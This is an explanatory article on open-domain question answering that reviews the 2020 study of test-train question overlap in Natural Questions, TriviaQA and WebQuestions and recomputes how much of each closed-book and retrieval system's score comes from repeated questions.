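# Closed-book and retrieval-based question answering when test questions do not repeat the training data

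## Two kinds of question-answering system and the tests used to compare them

Open-domain question answering is the task of answering factual questions on any subject without a source passage. For example, the answer to "who played pink in pink floyd the wall" is Bob Geldof, and a system can produce it in two ways. A closed-book model is a language model that answers using only its parameters, the numerical weights set during training. A retrieve-and-read system, also called open-book, first looks up documents, usually in Wikipedia, and then answers from them.

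In 2020 researchers at Google and Facebook tested both kinds of system on the same public sets of questions. Retrieval systems mostly scored higher, but closed-book models did well enough to suggest that a language model might itself serve as a store of facts. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) then reported that about 30% of the test questions were near-copies of training questions. The question about Pink is one of them, since the training data contains "who played pink in the movie the wall" with the same answer. A model gets the same score on the test question whether it learned about the film from general text or is repeating a pair it saw in training.

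### One question, two routes

Developers build a closed-book model in two stages. In pretraining, they train a network on a very large body of general text, often by having it fill in pieces removed from sentences. In fine-tuning, they train it further on examples of the task, here a few thousand to about 80,000 questions with their answers. The network could have learned that Geldof played Pink in either stage, from a sentence in the pretraining text or from a question about the role in the fine-tuning set.

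At test time the model gets only the question. An encoder converts the words into vectors, and a decoder writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, choosing the most probable token at each step. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, compare such a model to a student in a closed-book exam, who has to memorise the material beforehand.

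The retrieve-and-read route has more parts. Several later systems took theirs from Dense Passage Retrieval, or DPR, which Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, built at Facebook. They cut the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words. A copy of BERT, Google's text encoder, turned each passage into a vector of 768 numbers, and all the vectors went into a searchable index. The question about Pink then passes through four steps:

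1. A second BERT encoder turns the question into a vector of the same length.
2. The index returns the passages, up to 100 of them, whose vectors have the largest dot product with the question's vector.
3. A reader, also built on BERT, scores each returned passage for relevance and scores stretches of text inside it as candidate answers.
4. The system outputs the best-scoring stretch from the best-scoring passage.

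The reader can only copy its answer from the retrieved passages, so it can answer "Bob Geldof" if a passage on the film's cast is among them, but it will be wrong if none of them contains the name. On Natural Questions, a standard test set, the top 20 passages included the answer for 78.4% of questions and the top 100 for 85.4%. With BM25, an older method that matches keywords, the top 20 included it for 59.1%. Keyword search has trouble matching a question about a "bad guy" to a passage about a "villain", whereas learned vectors can put the two close together.

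### The five systems

The overlap study compared the closed-book models BART-large and T5-11B with the retrieval systems DPR, RAG and Fusion-in-Decoder. All of them are small or old by present standards, but the original finding is based on them.

BART-large is a Facebook model with 400 million parameters, pretrained to restore text that its developers had corrupted. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel fine-tuned it themselves to take a question as input and output the question followed by its answer. It answers using only the facts stored in its weights.

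T5-11B, from Google, is more than 25 times larger, at 11 billion parameters. Its pretraining combined gap-filling on C4, a large collection of web text, with supervised tasks such as translation and summarisation. The version in the comparison had an extra round of pretraining with salient span masking, which *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) introduced for a retrieval system. Ordinary masking hides words at random, and many of those can be restored from grammar alone. In "the pound is the currency of the UK", for example, grammar is enough to restore "of", but restoring "pound" takes knowledge. Salient span masking hides only names and dates, such as "United Kingdom" or "July 1969", which a tagger and a simple pattern search pick out beforehand. In the REALM experiments, the system answered 38.2% of Natural Questions development questions correctly with salient span masking, compared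 with 35.3% with random spans and 32.3% with random tokens.

Roberts and colleagues continued T5's pretraining this way for 100,000 steps on Wikipedia sentences. T5-11B's score on the official test set of TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, rose from 50.1% to 60.5%, and its score on Natural Questions rose from 32.6% to 34.8%. Hiding random spans in the same sentences produced no significant gain, so the choice of what to hide mattered. Because the extra sentences were not quiz questions, memorised question-answer pairs are unlikely to explain the ten-point rise on TriviaQA, though some of it may come from practice at producing names and dates. *MaskSearch* (2025) extends the technique by also hiding technical terms and numbers, and uses it to train models to search.

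DPR keeps its facts in the Wikipedia passages, but its three networks all learn from the training questions. The retriever's training data pairs each question *q* with one passage that holds the answer, *p⁺*, and several that do not, *p⁻*. Training minimises

L = −log [ exp(sim(q, p⁺)) / ( exp(sim(q, p⁺)) + Σ exp(sim(q, p⁻)) ) ]

where sim is the dot product of the two vectors. This pulls a question towards its own passage and pushes it away from the others. The wrong passages come cheaply: they are the right passages for the other questions in the same batch of 128, plus one per question that BM25 ranks highly but that lacks the answer. One consequence is easy to miss. A test question that repeats a training question should land close to a passage that the retriever has already learned to fetch, so a retrieval system can profit from repeated questions too.

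RAG, short for retrieval-augmented generation, comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. It joins DPR's retriever to BART-large, which writes the answer instead of copying it. For a question *x*, the probability of an answer *y* is a weighted sum over the retrieved passages *z*:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

For each retrieved passage, the model multiplies the retriever's weight for the passage by BART's probability for the answer given that passage, then sums the products. A variant of the model computes this sum separately for each token. Fine-tuning updates the question encoder and BART together but leaves the passage encoder and the index unchanged. The model therefore stores facts in both the Wikipedia index and BART's parameters.

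Fusion-in-Decoder, or FiD, is the strongest of the five. Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, gave a T5 model with 770 million parameters 100 passages retrieved by DPR. The encoder processes each passage separately, together with the question, and the decoder attends to all the passages at once as it writes the answer. Computing time therefore grows in proportion to the number of passages rather than its square. For a smaller version, going from 10 passages to 100 added 3.5 points on Natural Questions and 6 on TriviaQA.

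| System | What learns from the training questions | Where facts sit | Natural Questions score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | The whole model | Weights | 26.5 |
| T5-11B with salient span masking | The whole model | Weights | 36.6 |
| DPR | Both encoders and the reader | Wikipedia passages | 41.5 |
| RAG | Question encoder and BART (starting from DPR's trained retriever) | Wikipedia passages and BART's weights | 44.5 |
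| FiD (large) | T5 reader (DPR's retriever trained separately) | Wikipedia passages and T5's weights | 51.4 |

The later papers quote 36.6 for T5, while Roberts and colleagues give 34.8 in their own final table. The difference probably comes from the training data. For the 34.8, they held back a tenth of the training questions to choose the best checkpoint, whereas the T5 in the overlap study was also trained on the development questions.

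### Three sets of questions and one way of scoring

Natural Questions consists of real Google searches. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues built it from queries of eight words or more that several users had issued within a short time and that returned a Wikipedia page among the top five results. About 50 annotators then looked for an answer on the page. The original release has 307,373 training examples, many of them without a short answer. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) made the open-domain version by removing the pages and keeping only questions with an answer of at most five tokens.

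For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) scraped questions from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. Open-domain work uses the unfiltered collection of 110,495 question-answer pairs. WebQuestions is older and much smaller. Its questions came from following Google's search suggestions from a single question to related ones, and crowdworkers supplied answers from Freebase, a database of entities.

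| Dataset | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (open version) | 79,168 | 8,757 | 3,610 |
| TriviaQA (open version) | 78,785 | 8,837 | 11,313 |
| WebQuestions | 3,417 | 361 | 2,032 |

The official test sets for Natural Questions and TriviaQA are hidden, so Lee and colleagues used the original development questions for testing and held out a tenth of the training questions for development. Later papers used the same splits, with one exception. T5 was trained on a different split of TriviaQA, so the overlap study has no TriviaQA result for it.

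How hard retrieval is depends partly on who wrote the questions. Quiz writers know the answers and tend to include hints, which give keyword search more to work with than questions from people searching Google, who usually do not know the answer. Lee and colleagues found that the keyword method BM25 was sufficient on TriviaQA, but that learned retrieval clearly beat it on Natural Questions and WebQuestions.

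The score in all these papers is exact match (EM), the percentage of test questions for which the system's output is identical to any of the reference answers after both are lower-cased and stripped of articles, punctuation and extra spaces. A match is easier to get on TriviaQA, where any alias of the right entity counts and each question has 13.7 reference answers on average, compared with 2.4 for WebQuestions and 1.2 for Natural Questions.

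Because the tests accept so few wordings, they can count right answers as wrong. When the reference answer was Kate Mulgrew, T5 gave the actress's full name, Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew, and received no credit. Roberts and colleagues checked by hand 150 of T5's answers to Natural Questions that had been marked wrong. Twenty were right but phrased differently, another 20 were right but missing from the reference list, and 17 were responses to questions that nobody could answer without knowing when or in what context they were asked. Correcting for these cases raised T5's estimated accuracy to 57.8%. Retrieval systems probably lose less this way, since the reference answers in Natural Questions are stretches of Wikipedia text. However, the check covered only T5, so it does not show how much of the gap between the two kinds of system comes from wording.

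### The case for closed-book answering

Roberts and colleagues claimed that closed-book answering improves with model size and that the largest models compete with systems that look things up. The evidence clearly supports the effect of size. The T5 model with 220 million parameters scored 25.9% on Natural Questions and 23.8% on the TriviaQA development set, while the one with 11 billion scored 32.6% and 42.3%.

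The claim that closed-book models are competitive with retrieval systems needs qualification. With salient span masking, T5-11B beat the retrieval system of Lee and colleagues on Natural Questions, 34.8% to 33.3%, but it was well behind REALM at 40.4% and DPR at 41.5%. On WebQuestions, a related model of similar size reached 42.8%, the best result at the time and just above DPR's 42.4%. Izacard and Grave soon reached 44.1% on Natural Questions with a 770-million-parameter reader and plain keyword search over Wikipedia, a setup they noted takes up roughly as much memory as T5-11B.

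Still, the result mattered because a closed-book model needs no index or search step, and developers can add to the knowledge it stores by pretraining on ordinary unlabelled text. The paper acknowledges that the model gives no source for its answers, makes up plausible ones when it is unsure, and is not guaranteed to have learned any particular fact.

They also used the test to measure how much knowledge a model's parameters hold, reasoning that a model that sees only the question must draw on information it picked up in pretraining. None of the reading-comprehension datasets in T5's pretraining overlapped with the three test collections, and a version pretrained only on unlabelled text did about as well. But fine-tuning also changes the parameters, and the fine-tuning questions came from the same collections as the test questions. The model could therefore have learned the answer to the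 question about Pink from fine-tuning alone.

### What a correct answer may rest on

A system can get the answer "Bob Geldof" from a memorised question-answer pair, a fact learned in pretraining, or a passage read at test time. Exact match scores all three the same, but they help with different questions. A memorised pair helps only when someone asks the same question again, perhaps in other words. A fact learned in pretraining can help with questions outside the training set if the model can connect the question to the fact. A passage can supply facts the model never stored, but only if the retriever finds it and the reader uses it.

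A closed-book model has the first two sources available, and a retrieval system can have all three. For example, RAG answered 11.8% of questions correctly on Natural Questions when no retrieved passage contained the answer, where a reader that only copies would score zero. In another experiment, Lewis, Perez and colleagues had RAG write quiz clues about Hemingway. The retrieved passages influenced the first word of each book title, but their influence then faded. BART could finish the titles without any passages, so retrieval had prompted the model to produce titles it already stored.

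A passage that contains the answer string may not support the answer. Lee and colleagues give the example of a question about the number of districts in Alabama, to which the answer is seven. A passage that describes Alabama as one of seven states with a certain food tax contains the word "seven" but does not help answer the question.

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel sorted the test questions by what the training set contains. This shows where a system could have answered from a memorised question-answer pair, but determining whether it did requires other kinds of evidence.

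The 2020 comparison also did not isolate the effect of access to documents, because T5-11B and DPR differ in size, pretraining and design as well. Today's assistants can run with or without search, so researchers now often make the comparison within one model. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) also uses the version with retrieval to train the version without it. The teacher is a language model that reads retrieved evidence, and a student built on the same model learns to match its predictions without looking anything up at test time.

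## How many test questions already appeared in the training set

Lewis and colleagues compared the test questions in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions with each dataset's training questions to find out how much of each test a system could answer from memory. They posted the results in 2020 and published them in April 2021 at EACL, a European computational linguistics conference, where the paper won best short paper. They also released their annotations and code.

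### Two kinds of overlap

Each item in these datasets is a pair (q, a), where q is the question and a = {s₁, …, sₙ} is the set of reference answers, meaning all the wordings that count as correct. For a test pair (q, a) and a training set D, the authors define two relations:

- Answer overlap: D contains a pair (q′, a′) such that a and a′ share at least one reference answer. The question q′ can be about anything.
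- Question overlap: D contains a pair (q″, a″) such that q″ is a paraphrase of q and has the same answer.

A program can find answer overlap by comparing answer strings, normalised as they are for exact match. Many of these matches are coincidences. A random sample of overlapping answers from Natural Questions includes "8", "the 1830s" and Phil Simms, and "8" counts as overlapping if any training question, on any subject, has the answer 8. "Cloves" and "1,020 – 1,080 kg" did not match any training answer.

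Question overlap is harder to detect because two questions can have the same meaning without similar wording. "Who does april end up with on parks and rec" and "who does april marry in parks and rec" are both about the husband of a television character, despite the different verbs. Changing only "wrote" to "sang" in a question about a song, however, changes its meaning. Hand-written rules and automatic paraphrase classifiers miss some paraphrases and wrongly match some different questions, so the authors had people read the questions.

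### How the annotators looked for duplicates

Comparing every test question in Natural Questions with every training question would have meant about 286 million pairs. The authors instead drew 1,000 test questions at random from each dataset and used the answers to narrow the search:

1. For each test question, a program collected the training questions with a similar answer. Two answers counted as similar if they shared a reference, or if a reference for one contained a reference for the other, as "January 23 2018" contains "2018".
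2. If there were more than 50 such questions, the program kept the 50 that had the most words in common with the test question.
3. If there were none, it recorded the test question as not overlapping.
4. Otherwise, expert annotators, three in all, read the list and marked any training question that paraphrased the test question and had the same answer.

This search misses duplicates when two references name the same thing in unrelated words, such as "Britain" and "the UK". Natural Questions is the most likely to be affected because it has the fewest references per question. For very common answers, the cap of 50 can also exclude duplicates, starting with the most heavily reworded ones, because the program ranks by shared words. The authors tried to catch as many duplicates as possible and describe their figures as a tight lower bound.

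To check that the judgments were consistent, two annotators labelled the same 100 examples, and they agreed on 93% of them. Some of that agreement would have come about by luck. Most test questions have no duplicate, so two people answering "no" most of the time would often coincide even if neither had read the questions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The reported kappa of 0.85 implies a chance agreement of about 53%, so the annotators' agreement was 40 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 47.

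That agreement is high for a judgment about questions. Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition*, had people rate competing systems' answers to questions of the same kind. Pairs of raters agreed 85.7% of the time on whether an answer was definitely correct, with a kappa of 0.71. They agreed 61.3% of the time on whether a question was ambiguous, with a kappa of 0.23. Recognising a repeated question seems to be easier than either of these judgments.

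### What they found

| Dataset | Answer overlap (%) | Question overlap (%) | Answer overlap only (%) | No overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 63.6 | 32.5 | 31.1 | 36.4 |
| TriviaQA | 71.7 | 33.6 | 38.1 | 28.3 |
| WebQuestions | 57.9 | 27.5 | 30.4 | 42.1 |

The last two columns follow from the first two by subtraction. "Answer overlap only" is approximate because the question-overlap rates come from the samples of 1,000 and have a sampling error of two to three percentage points either way. The difference between Natural Questions and TriviaQA is well within that error.

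TriviaQA's answer overlap is high partly because its long lists of accepted aliases give each question more chances to match a training answer. Quiz writers also reuse answers. Joshi and colleagues counted 40,478 different answers among the 95,956 question-answer pairs in their main release, or about 2.4 questions per answer.

Test questions that overlapped with the training set often had more than one duplicate there. In Natural Questions, they had 2.8 on average, so each fine-tuning pass through the training data typically includes the same fact in several wordings.

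The duplicates below are typical. The spelling is as in the datasets.

| Dataset | Training question | Test question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | when is guardians of the galaxy vol 2 released | when did gaurdians of the galaxy 2 come out | May 5 2017 |
| Natural Questions | conquistador who defeated the incan empire in peru | who led the conquest of the incas in south america | Francisco Pizarro |
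| TriviaQA | what does a hygrometer measure? | What is measured by a Hygrometer? | Humidity |
| TriviaQA | which artist designed the logo for uk television childrens show blue peter? | Which famous individual created the 'Blue Peter' sailing ship logo? | Tony Hart |
| WebQuestions | what currency to take to side turkey? | what money to take to turkey? | Turkish lira |
| WebQuestions | who became president when roosevelt died in office? | who was president after franklin d. roosevelt? | Harry S Truman |

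Of 100 overlapping pairs sorted by how hard the match was to recognise, 81 differed by only a word or two, 14 required some ability to recognise a paraphrase, and 5 required a fuller understanding of the language. In one of the harder pairs, from TriviaQA, the test question asks on which North Sea island St Aidan and St Cuthbert both lived, while the training question asks where Aidan founded a monastery and adds that a folk-rock band has the same name as the island. A system that connects the two has done more than look up a stored string, so "memorisation" covers a range of abilities here.

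A few of the published WebQuestions pairs are doubtful as paraphrases. The annotators matched "where was bin laden found and killed?" with a training question about which country he was killed in. Both have the answer Abbottabad, which is wrong for the training question because it is a city. They also matched a question about the musical period Beethoven lived in with one about what music he composed. Such pairs arise because the crowdworkers who answered WebQuestions could choose only from what was on an entity's Freebase page, so they gave the same answer to different questions. The rate for this dataset may therefore include some false matches and miss some real ones.

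The count covers only the training sets. It excludes pretraining text and the development questions, which most developers use to choose between versions of a model. T5-11B also trained on the development questions, so it may have seen duplicates that were not counted. A model pretrained on web pages could have read some of TriviaQA's quiz questions and their answers there, and finding such copies in a very large corpus takes automatic methods.

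### Where the duplicates came from

None of the three datasets contains the same question twice in identical words. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that every question in Natural Questions is unique under exact string match. But exact matching counts two questions as different if even one letter differs, so misspelling "guardians" as "gaurdians" would be enough to make a repeated question count as unique.

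The makers of all three datasets then divided their questions at random, and a random split turns most of the repetition in a collection into overlap between training and test. Suppose that a fraction t of the questions goes into the training set, and that the collection contains m other wordings of some test question. The chance that at least one of them is in the training set is approximately

1 − (1 − t)ᵐ

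Joshi and colleagues put 80% of TriviaQA's question-answer pairs into the training set. If a test question appears in the collection once more in different words, there is an 80% chance that this duplicate is in the training set, and with two duplicates there is a 96% chance that at least one is. Developers usually want a larger training set for other reasons, but it makes overlap more likely.

The amount of repetition depends on how a dataset's makers gathered the questions. Natural Questions includes only queries that several people sent within a short time, so it favours popular subjects, such as new films and sports records, which people are also most likely to ask about in different words. Kwiatkowski and colleagues saw a sign of this in 2019, when they found that 79% of the Wikipedia pages in their development set (the source of the open-domain test questions) also appeared in the training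 set. They used this overlap in a simple baseline that found the training question closest to each new one and copied its annotation. When picking the paragraph that holds the answer, this baseline scored 32.4 on F1, which combines precision and recall, compared with 27.8 for always picking the first paragraph.

The quiz writers behind TriviaQA drew on the same general knowledge, so two of them could easily have asked about King Arthur's sword independently. The method used to collect WebQuestions produced rewordings. Its makers started with "Where was Barack Obama born?", removed the name, the words before it, or the words after it, and had Google suggest ways to complete the rest. They repeated this with each suggestion until they had visited a million questions. Keeping the name while varying the other words can easily produce the same question twice, and the two questions about money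 for Turkey seem to be an example.

### Whether repeated questions are a flaw

People ask the same questions repeatedly, and some researchers think a test should reflect this. In *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) built a dataset from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, where users ask for simple explanations. They argue that similar questions are an inherent property of the web, and that a model should be free to use any plausible method, including finding the nearest old question and returning its answer. They split their data by date, with training questions from 2018 and earlier and test questions from the second half of 2019, so any repeats in the test are questions that a system launched at the start of 2019 would have met.

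In *PAQ*, Patrick Lewis, who also led the overlap study, Wu and colleagues (2021) tried to generate the repeated questions in advance. They treat a test set as a sample from the distribution of questions people ask, and reason that a large enough sample from the same distribution will include many of the test questions. Their software generated 65 million question-answer pairs from Wikipedia, and their question-answering system, RePAQ, answers a new question by finding the most similar stored one. RePAQ was about as accurate as RAG. A 29-megabyte version scored 26.8% in the EfficientQA competition and won the prize for the smallest system to pass 25%. This is a sensible design for a company that wants fast, cheap answers to common questions.

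The objection to repeated questions is that researchers such as Roberts and colleagues were using these tests to measure what a model had learned in pretraining, which a repeated question cannot show. Repeats can also hide a fault in a retrieval system. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) reports that a system writing paragraph-length answers to questions from ELI5, an earlier dataset from the same Reddit forum, did about as well with random passages as with the ones it had retrieved. According to the paper, a major reason was the large overlap between training and validation questions, which the makers of ELI5 had tried to remove by comparing words.

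The size of that overlap is disputed, and estimates depend heavily on the definition of a paraphrase. The original estimate was 81% of validation questions. Yu and colleagues took 104 questions, retrieved the seven closest training questions for each, and rated the similarity on a four-point scale. Only 23.1% had a real paraphrase. Another 31.7% had a match with a similar intention but a different literal meaning or different assumptions. For example, only one of two questions about blood transfusions was based on the premise that red blood cells carry DNA. *New Methods & Metrics for LFQA tasks* (2021) compared the questions by computer and also found significant overlap, but much less than the original estimate. The figures for the three short-answer datasets are probably less sensitive to the definition, since a duplicate there must also have the same short answer.

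More recent data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt and vote on two models' replies, supports both sides. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined 197,217 single-turn conversations from November 2024 to April 2025. Removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by 20% on average, and 7.3% of December's prompts appeared again word for word in January. Users do repeat prompts, but this gives a developer with last month's prompts an advantage on this month's test, and the gains from training on Arena data may not carry over to other tests. In one experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in fine-tuning from zero to 70% raised a model's win rate on Arena-style prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

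Whether repeats belong in a test therefore depends on what the score is for. Even when the goal is to predict how well a system will serve its users, the rates of about 30% are a poor guide to how often people repeat a question. Natural Questions includes each query only once, however many people typed it, which lowers the rate by removing the most common repeats. The random split raises the rate, because it lets a system train on questions from the same months as the test, while a system in actual use can train only on earlier questions.

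For the EfficientQA competition, Min and colleagues collected new questions by the same method as Natural Questions but had them labelled in early 2019, slightly after the originals. DPR scored 36.6% on these, compared with 41.5% on the original test. The organisers attribute a slight drop in their baselines' scores to the change of date, but they did not separate the effect of fewer repeated questions from that of newer subjects.

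## Scores when repeated questions are removed

Lewis and colleagues used their annotations to compare the five systems on repeated and new questions. They trained only BART themselves. The developers of DPR, RAG, FiD and T5 sent them the answers those systems had already given, which Lewis and colleagues then sorted by what the training set contained.

The two kinds of overlap divide the test questions into three subsets, each of which calls for a different ability:

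- Question overlap: a system can do well by storing question-answer pairs and recognising a reworded question.
- Answer overlap only: the question is new, but a system could manage by choosing from a fixed list of training answers.
- No overlap: the system has to get the answer from pretraining or from a document.

The table gives exact-match scores on Natural Questions. The last two rows are baselines that can only return the answer to the most similar training question.

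| System | Total | Question overlap | Answer overlap only | No overlap | Overlap gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 | 36.8 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 | 45.9 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 | 50.1 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 | 67.8 |
| BART-large | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 66.8 |
| Nearest neighbour, dense | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 69.4 |
| Nearest neighbour, TF-IDF | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 56.8 |

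The overlap gap in the last column is a system's score on question-overlap items minus its score on the no-overlap subset. The gap is 77.2 − 9.4 = 67.8 points for T5 and 71.3 − 34.5 = 36.8 points for FiD. T5 has the highest score on repeated questions, but it answers fewer than one in ten of the no-overlap questions correctly, compared with about one in three for FiD.

The gap is informative only alongside the scores, because a system that got every question wrong would have no gap. BART's gap is almost the same as T5's, but T5 correctly answers about twelve times as many no-overlap questions.

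These subsets are small enough for chance to matter. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The annotated sample for Natural Questions contains about 325 repeated questions, so T5's score of 77.2 on them has a standard error of 2.3 points. The no-overlap subset has at least 364 questions, and the standard errors there are at most 1.5 points for T5 and 2.5 for FiD. If the two scores are treated as independent, FiD's 25-point lead on no-overlap questions is more than eight times its standard error. T5's 6-point lead on repeated questions is less than twice its standard error and could be partly due to chance. *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering* (Liu, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) reports a smaller lead for T5, 81.5% to 78.9%, on 837 repeated questions annotated by a different procedure.

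### How much of each total comes from repeated questions

A system's total is the average of its three subset scores, weighted by the size of each subset:

total ≈ 0.325 × (question overlap) + 0.311 × (answer overlap only) + 0.364 × (no overlap)

For T5 this gives 25.1 + 6.9 + 3.4 = 35.4. Questions that repeat a training question account for 25.1 of those points, or about 71% of T5's correct answers. The next table shows the same calculation for the other systems. Lewis and colleagues do not report these percentages, which are calculated from the published scores.

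| System | Points from repeated questions | Points from new questions | Share of correct answers that are to repeated questions | Score with repeated questions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 23.2 | 27.6 | 46% | 41–42 |
| RAG | 23.0 | 19.9 | 54% | 29–32 |
| DPR | 22.6 | 17.8 | 56% | 26–28 |
| T5-11B | 25.1 | 10.3 | 71% | 15–17 |
| BART-large | 22.0 | 3.5 | 86% | 5–7 |

All five systems get between 22 and 25 points from repeated questions, so almost all of the difference between FiD's total of 51.4 and BART's 26.5 comes from the other two thirds of the test. Repeated questions therefore make the systems look more alike than they are. On the full test, DPR beats T5 by less than 5 points, which made closed-book answering look competitive in 2020. Without the repeated questions, DPR's lead over T5 grows to about 11 points, and FiD's grows from 15 to about 25.

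The figures are approximate because the size of the question-overlap subset is estimated from a sample of 1,000 questions. If the subset's true share of the test were three percentage points higher or lower, repeated questions would account for between 67% and 74% of T5's correct answers and between 42% and 49% of FiD's. The weighted sums also fall 0.6 to 1.6 points short of the published totals, possibly because the sample was slightly harder than the full test. The last column gives ranges because of this gap. The lower figure is the average of the scores on the two remaining subsets, and the higher one comes from subtracting the points for repeated questions from the published total.

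Lewis and colleagues write that most of the performance of every model they studied comes from overlapping data. This is true if "overlapping" includes questions that share only an answer with the training set. The two overlapping subsets together account for about three quarters of FiD's correct answers and 90% of T5's, but repeated questions alone account for less than half of FiD's.

Memorisation could explain 71% of T5's correct answers, but T5 might have answered some of these questions from facts it picked up in pretraining.

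### TriviaQA and the exception of WebQuestions

The corresponding scores for the other two datasets are below. FiD's developers did not test it on WebQuestions. T5 has no TriviaQA scores because its developers divided that dataset differently.

| Dataset | System | Total | Question overlap | Answer overlap only | No overlap | Overlap gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | FiD | 67.6 | 87.5 | 66.9 | 42.8 | 44.7 |
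| TriviaQA | DPR | 57.9 | 80.4 | 59.6 | 31.6 | 48.8 |
| TriviaQA | RAG | 56.8 | 82.7 | 54.7 | 29.2 | 53.5 |
| TriviaQA | BART-large | 26.7 | 67.3 | 16.3 | 0.8 | 66.5 |
| TriviaQA | Nearest neighbour, dense | 28.9 | 81.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 | 81.5 |
| TriviaQA | Nearest neighbour, TF-IDF | 23.5 | 68.8 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 68.8 |
| WebQuestions | RAG | 45.5 | 81.0 | 45.8 | 21.1 | 59.9 |
| WebQuestions | T5-11B | 44.7 | 82.1 | 44.5 | 22.0 | 60.1 |
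| WebQuestions | DPR | 42.4 | 74.1 | 39.8 | 22.2 | 51.9 |
| WebQuestions | BART-large | 27.4 | 71.5 | 20.7 | 1.6 | 69.9 |
| WebQuestions | Nearest neighbour, dense | 26.4 | 78.8 | 17.1 | 0.0 | 78.8 |
| WebQuestions | Nearest neighbour, TF-IDF | 19.4 | 63.9 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 63.9 |

The results on TriviaQA are much like those on Natural Questions, but BART is the only closed-book model tested on TriviaQA. Therefore, only Natural Questions provides evidence that a large closed-book model loses far more than retrieval systems on new questions.

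On WebQuestions, however, the three systems are effectively tied on the no-overlap subset. T5 scores 22.0, RAG 21.1 and DPR 22.2, and these differences are smaller than the standard error of each score, which is between 1.4 and 2 points depending on whether the subset comes from the whole test set or only from the annotated sample. T5 and RAG also have nearly the same scores on the other two subsets. By the same calculation as before, repeated questions account for about half of each system's correct answers.

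Training set size probably explains part of this. WebQuestions has less than a twentieth as many training questions as Natural Questions, so an answer can be missing from its training set and still be very well known. Lewis and colleagues list "Queen Victoria" and "Brasília" among the no-overlap answers for WebQuestions. Their list for Natural Questions includes Hermann Ebbinghaus, a nineteenth-century psychologist. The pretraining data of a model trained on web text will include many mentions of Queen Victoria, even if she does not appear in its fine-tuning data.

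Results in an early version of the T5 paper by Roberts and colleagues, which gives the scores used in the overlap study, also suggest that T5 relies on pretraining here. Extra pretraining on names and dates in Wikipedia sentences raised T5-11B's score from 37.4% to 44.7% on WebQuestions, but only from 34.5% to 36.6% on Natural Questions. Memorised question-answer pairs are unlikely to explain the 7-point rise on WebQuestions or the similar gain on TriviaQA.

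Retrieval systems may also be at a disadvantage on WebQuestions because its reference answers are names of Freebase entities. The reference answers in Natural Questions are spans of Wikipedia text, which a reader model can copy exactly.

Liu and colleagues divided the new questions more finely and found some differences despite the tie. T5 scored 25.8% on WebQuestions questions that mention a person, place or thing absent from the training questions, compared with 31.9% for RAG and 31.3% for DPR. It was slightly ahead on new combinations of familiar elements, with 35.4% against 33.4% for RAG and 31.1% for DPR. Liu and colleagues also point out that many of the names counted as unfamiliar in WebQuestions are common ones that a larger training set would have included.

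The abstract of the overlap study reports a mean difference of 63 points between repeated and non-repeated data across all three datasets. Lewis and colleagues changed this to 61 in the 2021 version. The plain average of the overlap gaps in the preprint's table is about 60 points with the nearest-neighbour baselines and about 56 without them. The individual scores are a better guide than any of these averages, which combine gaps as different as 37 and 82 points.

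### A system that knows only old questions

The nearest-neighbour baselines measure how well a system can do using only the training questions and their answers. Given a test question, the program finds the most similar training question and returns its answer. The TF-IDF version measures similarity by shared words, giving rare words more weight, and needs no training. The dense version converts both questions into vectors with DPR's question encoder and compares them by dot product. Neither version uses Wikipedia or generates text.

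Both can return only answers from the training data, so they always score zero on the no-overlap subset. They get a few of the other new questions right when the most similar training question happens to have the same answer.

The dense baseline scores 26.7 on Natural Questions, compared with 26.5 for BART, and 28.9 on TriviaQA, compared with 26.7. BART scores higher on WebQuestions, 27.4 to 26.4. The difference on Natural Questions is too small to be meaningful, but the difference on TriviaQA, which is measured over 11,313 questions, is more than three times its standard error.

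BART's totals are therefore no evidence that it uses facts from pretraining, because a system with no such facts does about as well. The subset scores suggest that BART does not work quite like a lookup table, though. On TriviaQA it beats the dense baseline on new questions with familiar answers, 16.3 to 11.2, but does much worse on repeated questions, 67.3 to 81.5. BART mostly memorised, but not especially well, since it missed about a third of the repeated questions after seeing a paraphrase of each one, with its answer, during fine-tuning.

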